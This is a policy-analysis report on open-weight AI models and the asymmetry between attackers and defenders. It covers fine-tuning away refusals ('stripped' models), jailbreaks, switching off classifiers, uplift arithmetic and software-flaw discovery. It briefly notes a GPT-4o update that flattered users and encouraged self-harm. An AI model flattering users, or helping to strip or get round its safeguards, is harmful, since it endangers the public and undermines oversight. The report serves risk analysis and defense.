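# Attacker-defender asymmetry in AI misuse and the safeguard gap in open-weight models

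## What are open-weight models, and what is the asymmetry claim?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the best-known AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and users reach it through an app or a paid connection. A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up this control over access. Researchers and businesses benefit a good deal from this, but it could also help anyone who wants to use a model to do harm. Many people who work on AI safety accept some version of the asymmetry claim, which is roughly that a single malicious user may be able to do serious damage, while preventing it requires care from every company that builds a capable model.

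### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The weights then determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Copying the finished weights costs no more than copying any other large file.

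Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access that developers can give to a model. Google gave outsiders no access to its Flamingo model. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic offers Claude through its own application and also lets customers send it requests from their own software. OpenAI goes a little further with GPT-5 by letting customers train a version for their own needs. In all these cases, the company keeps the weights. Meta and DeepSeek, however, let anyone download the weights of Llama 4 and R1.

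Someone who has the weights can run the model on a machine they own or rent (self-hosting), so the developer sees none of their requests. They can also study how the model works, train it further, and share the altered copy. A hosting site may take down the original page, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and technical skill to run and retrain, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Someone with little technical skill and only a laptop can download the best of these models but cannot do much with it without help.

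### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

News reports often call these models "open source", which overstates how open most of them are. Source code lets a programmer see how a program works and rebuild it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, and most developers publish neither. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative, the body that sets the usual standard. None came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. Fully open models exist, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, but they are mainly research tools.

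Licences also differ. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts them by how much they permit. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model freely. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Meta forbids certain uses of Llama.

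However, a licence is a contract and places no technical limit on how the weights are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. For misuse, the availability of the weights therefore matters much more than the missing data or the licence terms.

### Who publishes them

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models. Besides Moonshot, the main ones are DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM series), and the e-commerce group Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Mozilla looked at traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Eight of the ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The count leaves out people who go directly to a developer or run a model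 at home, so it is at best a rough guide to popularity.

American companies are again releasing open-weight models after a period of few releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Meta has its Llama and Muse models, Google has Gemma, and Amazon released the weights of a large model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. Two days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Ergo as the strongest American open-weight model and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest in the world. Open-weight models still trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that this capability lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

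### Safeguards and tampering

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are inside the weights. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. In data filtering, which happens earlier, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

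Deployment safeguards work from outside the model. They include classifiers (programs that scan requests and replies for dangerous content), account monitoring, identity checks and bans. If a customer of a closed service asks for help with ransomware in ten different wordings, one may get past the refusal training, but a classifier can still block the reply and the company can close the account. Developers can publish such filters with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. For a downloaded model, the safeguards that matter are therefore the ones in the weights.

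Users can change the weights, though, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of data. Most fine-tuning is benign. Bengio and colleagues mention models that developers have adapted to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. But fine-tuning works on any data, so anyone who can do it can also train a model to answer questions it used to refuse.

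Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards. It can be accidental. A company might fine-tune a model on harmless customer-service transcripts and unknowingly make it refuse less, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which common, innocent datasets had this effect. Tampering differs from jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get past the model's refusals without changing its weights. Jailbreaks also work on closed models. Some closed models can be tampered with too, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service and customers can use it to override safeguards, but the company still runs the model and can withdraw it.

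A stripped model is one whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. Researchers therefore treat tamper resistance as a matter of degree, and usually measure it by how much training an attacker needs to remove the safeguards.

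### Uplift and marginal risk

A model stripped of its safeguards that answers every question is not necessarily dangerous, because its answers may be wrong or no better than what someone could find in a library.

Uplift is how much more harm a person can cause with a model than without it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful uplift for novices trying to develop biological weapons. These results do not establish that the models provide such uplift.

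Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. A model can offer a great deal of uplift but carry almost no marginal risk if an equally good one has been on the internet for months. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports a comparison of this sort, which OpenAI made before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and then compared it with other open and closed models. Even after fine-tuning, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level for biology.

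The comparison is informative but imperfect, because users of o3 had to get past OpenAI's deployment safeguards and users of a stripped gpt-oss do not. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each adds little to the one before.

### What every side grants

Almost no one in this dispute denies that open-weight models have benefits. The clearest is privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. The model can also work without an internet connection. Mozilla, a longtime advocate of open software, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

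Lower cost is another advantage of open-weight models. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

Independent researchers depend on open weights for work they cannot do through a closed service, such as tracing what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best available at the time. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about its model.

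Open weights also let users avoid depending on a single supplier. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and three days later had to turn away new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company planned to publish the weights within days, after which other firms could host the model themselves. If the model were closed, customers who had been turned away would have to wait for Moonshot to have capacity again.

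Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed in July 2026 that open models can widen access, competition and customers' control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He rejected the further claim that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers.

### The claim in two parts

People often state the asymmetry claim in one breath. It has two parts, and either could be true without the other.

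The one-user part of the claim is that **one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm**. This would also apply to closed models if somebody got past their safeguards. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a concern to be resolved by testing before release. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern, though that does not establish how likely one is. The one-user part does not hold for fraud, for example, because each additional fraudster with a chatbot adds only the fraud that one person can commit.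 It applies only to harms that a single person or small group can start and that then spread or do great damage at once.

Part of the asymmetry claim is that **one release of a capable model without lasting safeguards makes it available to everyone who would misuse it, however careful other developers are**. Tse and colleagues explain how this can happen even though most people lack the skill to tamper with a large model. They distinguish ordinary users, who don't modify the model, from skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to an AI company's. A release reaches all these groups at once, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. If one capable team strips the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download and run that version. Z.ai put its name to this account, which gives it some weight because the company publishes leading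 open-weight models itself.

Caution by some companies offers limited protection. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Companies also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have published it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI could not have recalled and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

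The one-release part of the claim depends on two qualifications. "Capable" means that the model provides real uplift beyond what is already available, so the claim is about marginal risk. "Without lasting safeguards" excludes models whose safeguards survive tampering and models that never learned the dangerous material. If either condition fails, a release can reach every malicious user in the world and still add little danger. If both hold and the one-user part is also true, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer of a capable model.

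Both supporters and opponents of this argument have a stake in it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and have both warned policymakers in Washington about powerful open ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, respond that the resulting rules could entrench the largest companies. Two days after that report, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other firms signed a letter supporting open weights. OpenAI also signed it over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

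## Why might one bad actor be enough when safety needs many careful developers?

Both parts of the asymmetry claim rest on the same arithmetic. An event that is unlikely on any one occasion becomes likely over enough occasions, and if a single occurrence does the damage, the people trying to prevent it have to succeed every time. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about whether real attackers and developers fit its assumptions closely enough.

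### The arithmetic

Suppose n people each attempt a catastrophic attack, and each succeeds independently with probability p. Each attacker fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten attackers each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. With a hundred attackers, it is 63%. If a safeguard cuts each attacker's chance tenfold, to 0.1%, the risk from ten attackers falls to 1%.

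| Attackers | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the risk that at least one attacker succeeds is low, halving the number of attackers or each one's chance of success roughly halves that risk, but when the risk is high, it barely changes. For example, if a thousand attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success and a safeguard halves that chance, the risk that at least one succeeds only falls from nearly 100% to 99.3%.

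The formula applies to developers too. Suppose ten companies each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each withholds it with probability 95%. The probability that all ten withhold their models is 0.95^10, or 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one releases. If the companies face the same choice with each of five generations of models, the chance of at least one release rises to 92%.

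Combining the two calculations shows why a careful company might feel that its care is wasted. In an invented example, ten attackers can get past the safeguards of closed models, a hundred can use a released model, and each attacker has a 1% chance of success. If ten companies each have a 95% chance of keeping their models closed, the overall risk of a successful attack is 31%. If one company becomes certain to keep its model closed, the risk falls to 29%. If all ten do, it falls to 9.6%.

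### Weakest links

Economists studied this kind of problem long before language models existed. A public good is something that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air. In the standard theory, the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the result can instead depend on only the smallest or the largest contribution. A city wall of uneven height is a weakest-link good, because it protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch. A cure for a disease is a best-shot good, because one successful team is enough for everybody.

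Withholding a dangerous model works only if every developer that has one withholds it. If nine companies hold back and a tenth releases its model, anyone can still download the tenth's. Attackers, however, need only one successful attempt to cause a catastrophe, even if ninety-nine others fail.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how much effort people make when each bears the cost of their own effort and benefits if the whole system holds. If the system is only as reliable as its weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the person who does least, so effort depends on whoever has the lowest benefit relative to cost. When people's costs differ, adding more people makes the system less reliable, because any newcomer may be the new weakest link. If everyone's costs are the same, adding people changes nothing, and the level of effort they can settle on is also the best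 one for the group.

AI developers are not identical. A company that markets itself on safety has more reason to be careful than one trying to win users quickly, so Varian's gloomier result probably fits better. The problem is the gap between the most and least careful developers, since his other result shows that having many developers isn't a problem in itself. A rule that binds the least careful may achieve more than further effort by everyone else. Varian similarly recommends that, for weakest-link systems, courts set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

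*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, free-riding. Safety measures cost the company that takes them but benefit everyone, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others. This fits safety research well, because anyone can use the results, but it fits release decisions less well. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary ones, since anyone who slacks also lowers the total for themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

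When safety depends on the weakest link, it can fail because people expect the worst of each other. Varian's model has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody makes any effort, because your own effort is wasted if you expect someone else to make none. A developer who argues that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway is reasoning the same way. The argument may be correct, but if every developer accepts it, they will all release models that each would have preferred to see withheld.

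### Developers who mean well

A company can make a harmful release without being reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for the world, any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the value of the action, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore effectively decides for the group. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

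The more people who can take a harmful action on their own, the more likely it is that one of them will. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. They also give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

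The unilateralist's curse is a real concern for open-weight models, since companies that publish weights often sincerely believe they are doing good. But it is a problem only when a release is harmful on balance. If a release is beneficial, it is useful that one company can go ahead while others hesitate, so the curse can't be used to judge whether a particular release is a mistake. It also depends on people making independent errors. AI developers rely on many of the same tests, and if those tests miss a danger, ten companies' judgments may be little more informative than one.

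Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should set a higher bar for acting, or defer to a majority vote. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. They acknowledge a counterexample in Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They also note the reverse problem, in which one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. A safety pact that required every developer's signature would have this weakness.

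### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Building a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, whether from hatred, delusion, curiosity or a plan to extort money.

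His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. Some people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

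The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they produce one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities might survive. If they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The attackers and effort are the same in both cases, but in the second only one group has to succeed.

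Ordinary remedies work badly against this kind of threat. Varian also models a contest between an attacker and a defender, in which the attacker gives up if its ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's. But members of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even at great cost. Bostrom estimates that even halving their number would reduce the risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one such person or thousands to devastate civilization, and halving the number helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. He adds that one actor's decision to be more cautious would do practically nothing to reduce this risk. The general solution he considers is policing based on constant surveillance of everybody, though he leaves others to weigh the arguments against it.

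Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is already becoming vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but it is weaker against the hypothesis itself, which concerns technologies that may not exist yet and that past trends may not help us predict.

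### How many people could do it?

The n in the formula counts only people who would like to cause a catastrophe and also have the skill and materials to do it. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts only people who could both obtain a civilization-ending weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the basic designs are fairly well known.

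For biotechnology, Sotos had to use a rough substitute. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more. He then applied the same formula as above, counting in years. If each person had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of setting off a catastrophe, the median time until it happened would be about 39 years. This is hardly a forecast, because Sotos assumes that somebody has discovered a genetic technique capable of ending civilization, that all these researchers could use it, and that it never fails.

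His count is more informative when combined with Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, the expected number among the 180,000 people with the skill is 0.18, which means about a one-in-six chance that there is at least one. If an AI model gave the same skill to a hundred times as many people, the expected number would be 18, and there would almost certainly be at least one. By this estimate, most of the added danger comes from people who could not previously have attempted an attack, which is why tests of uplift for novices matter so much.

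The calculation treats motive and skill as unrelated, and they probably aren't. Years of laboratory training put a person among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and Bostrom suggests screening people who apply to work in sensitive labs. But someone may acquire the skill in order to do harm. Sotos points out that one person who is both capable and certain to act is enough, however harmless everyone else is. Even with a model's knowledge and advice, though, an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the physical work.

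### Attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, but those who follow the same model's advice don't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advice is sound, in which case each attacker succeeds 10% of the time, and a 90% chance that it contains a mistake that makes every attempt fail. Each attacker still has a 1% chance of success. But with a hundred attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10%, not the 63% that the formula gives.

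A single event can also raise every attacker's chance of success at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its AI assistant is safe enough, includes a simulation of a jailbreak that becomes public. If the safeguards stop working, all users, even those halfway through an attempt, have the same chance of success as if the assistant had no safeguards. Publishing a model stripped of its safeguards has a similar effect, and nobody can undo it.

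An attempted attack also affects later attempts, because people respond to it. Scott Alexander relies on this in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He observes that most bioterrorists are bad at killing people, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that someone will then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and that governments will panic and act long before anyone wipes out a town.

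The argument has some force, since governments often react strongly to small attacks. But the median is a poor measure of a danger that depends on one rare success. If 99 attacks in 100 kill nobody and the hundredth starts a pandemic, the median death toll is still zero. A ban also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, although a government could block later releases or restrict access to materials. Alexander himself acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. But he thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will get people's attention in any case.

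### Attacks take many steps

A complicated attack can fail at any step. If it has ten necessary steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). A defender who can make any one step impossible stops the attack completely, so from this point of view the asymmetry favors the defender.

Computer security has a well-known version of this argument. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin divide an intrusion into seven phases, which they call a kill chain. The phases run from researching the target, through delivering malicious software and taking control of a machine, to stealing or damaging data. Defenders can stop an intrusion by blocking any one phase. Attackers also tend to reuse their tools, so defenders learn from each failed attempt. In one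 example, a group attempted three intrusions over seven months. The defenders blocked the first and, while studying it, discovered a previously unknown method of attack. The group used that method again three months later, with changes elsewhere, and failed again. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

This is a serious objection to the claim that one attacker is enough, but it has limits. If ten attackers each have an 11% chance, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets through. An attacker who can try each step twice has a 96% chance of passing each step and a 66% chance of completing the attack. The objection also holds only if every step is necessary and the attacker can't get around a blocked one. And the defenders in the example were watching their own network, whereas nobody is watching a person who questions a self-hosted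 model at home, so the early steps of an attack may give defenders nothing to learn from.

The same multiplication can work in the attacker's favour. If a model's advice raises the chance of success at each of the ten steps from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack more than triples, from 11% to 35%. An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests filters against jailbreaks, gives a more extreme example, in which a person with a model that answers everything completes each step 95% of the time. With the filters in place, the person gets equally detailed help 60% of the time, and in the other 40% the help is half as detailed and the step works only half the time. The average success rate per step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The success rates are assumptions, and most real projects allow more than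 one try at each step. But if anything like this is true, the many steps in an attack make the filters around a closed model more valuable, and someone using an equally capable model with its safeguards removed would still complete each step 95% of the time.

### Harms that add up

Unlike the harm from a pandemic, the harm from most crime depends heavily on how many people commit it. For fraud, the total is roughly the number of offenders multiplied by the attempts each makes, the share of attempts that succeed, and the victims' loss per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four quantities to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single quantity explained the increase across the nine. Murray and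 colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the experts they consulted disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

For this kind of harm, partial protection is worth having. If a thousand fraudsters each make ten attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and take $5,000 from each victim, they steal $500,000 a year. A measure that deters half of them prevents $250,000 of those losses, even if the other half continue. Sexual images made without consent are similar. One offender can do terrible harm to one victim, but the number of victims still depends largely on the number of offenders. A careful developer can do some good even if a careless one releases an equivalent model, because some offenders won't make the effort to find and run it.

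Harm that accumulates over many attacks can still be large. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, a few hundred bombers could devastate civilization, though no single bomber could. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Some cyberattacks also do cumulative harm, as when a criminal extorts one company after another, but a program that spreads by itself could do enormous damage after a single success.

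### Which versions hold

The claim that one malicious user may be enough is sound for a contagious pathogen, and perhaps for a self-spreading cyberattack. But it counts against releasing a model only if some people have the motive, can get the materials and lack only what the model provides, and if defenders cannot reliably block any of the remaining steps. Neither condition can be settled by arithmetic. Both depend on facts about laboratories, suppliers and actual models, and the answers may differ between biology and hacking.

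The claim that one release is enough rests on fewer assumptions. It does not depend on whether attempts are independent or how many steps an attack has, because people only have to copy a file. It still requires that the marginal risk is real and that the safeguards can be removed. If both are true, the claim holds for fraud as well as for pandemics, though fraud would mean more crime and a pandemic could be a catastrophe.

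When a careless developer makes an attack easier, companies that sell dangerous materials, sites that host models, police forces and health agencies can all still stop it. The Belfer Center study of a first AI-enabled terrorist attack examines mistakes by distributors and governments as well as by developers. People sometimes say that safety requires every developer to be careful, but this is true only where a model's refusal is the last barrier that works.

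## When do attackers gain more than defenders from the same technology?

AI can also improve the barriers outside a model, such as secure software, vaccines and police work. Whether a capable model makes people less safe therefore depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Researchers call this the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war for how easy it is to attack compared with defend.

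### What the balance measures

The usual measure of the offence-defence balance is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If one country must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that any such figure applies only to specific opponents, a specific goal and a specific form of attack. For instance, stealing a hospital's records may be much easier than shutting down its computers.

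*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including the likelihood of an attack and the amount of damage. It concludes that judging which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful, since the aim is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for planning security research, but a company about to publish a model's weights still has to judge whether the release would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends mostly on what an attack costs compared with the defence against it, whether a fix exists, and how quickly the fix reaches the people who need it.

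### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how much both sides invest as well as the ratio between their investments, so it can shift even when both get better tools. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go around the end. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader is much worse off, even though the ratio is unchanged.

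Their software example applies the same logic to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the people responsible for the software don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker randomly finds A of them while the defender randomly finds D. On average, the defender also finds a fraction D/N of the flaws the attacker found, so the attacker can still exploit A × (1 − D/N) of them.

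If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of the 100 flaws in a program, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

For simplicity, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that both sides may find the same flaws more often with automated tools than with human searchers, which would favour the defender.

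A bigger problem is that the formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, even though someone still has to fix it. The table shows how many usable flaws the attacker has in the same program if the defender fixes only some of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
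| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 87.5 |

If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, the turning point never comes, and each improvement both sides share leaves the attacker with more.

Many organisations also spend very little on security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is useful in practice only if companies invest in defence. If a company invests nothing, an attacker who invests something will beat it.

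### Whether a fix exists, and how it spreads

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they discover, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Some critics, drawing on arguments from computer security, said that attackers could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether this reasoning works outside software.

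Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to users' machines. Attackers might well have found the flaw by themselves, which limits what they learn from its publication.

In biology, research that helps someone make a new virus may not help defenders much, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, since a centrifuge design that helps a country build a bomb doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

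Sometimes a fix exists but is too expensive to adopt widely. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world.

A publication most helps people with enough skill to use it but not enough to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Published weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train a model.

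They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of openness, which may still outweigh the harm. They also think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. This standard is stricter than marginal risk because it counts the combined effect of many releases.

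### Biology, sexual images and software

According to Bengio and colleagues, one study suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Giving defenders a better model may not be enough to correct this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Researchers also have to test any promising vaccine or drug on people, manufacture it and distribute it, which takes months at best and often years. Checks on who can buy dangerous materials avoid this delay because they work before an attack.

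Synthetic sexual images leave the victim with almost no defence, and giving the victim a better AI model doesn't help. The offender needs only an ordinary photograph, and the victim's only real precaution is to keep every picture of themselves off the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem in a case where criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detected fake voices might have stopped that fraud, but detection does much less for the victim of a sexual image, who may be humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake. Websites can delete copies and police can prosecute, but usually only after the image has spread.

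Software is the best of the three for defenders, since a fix usually exists and costs almost nothing to copy. If defenders can gain an advantage anywhere by using AI first, it should be in software.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public but offered early access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners and promises up to $100 million of free use.

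One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Maintainers have fixed both flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on May 22 that about fifty partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

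Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and fixes came much more slowly there. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies using a publicly available Claude model had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was faster largely because they were fixing their own code.

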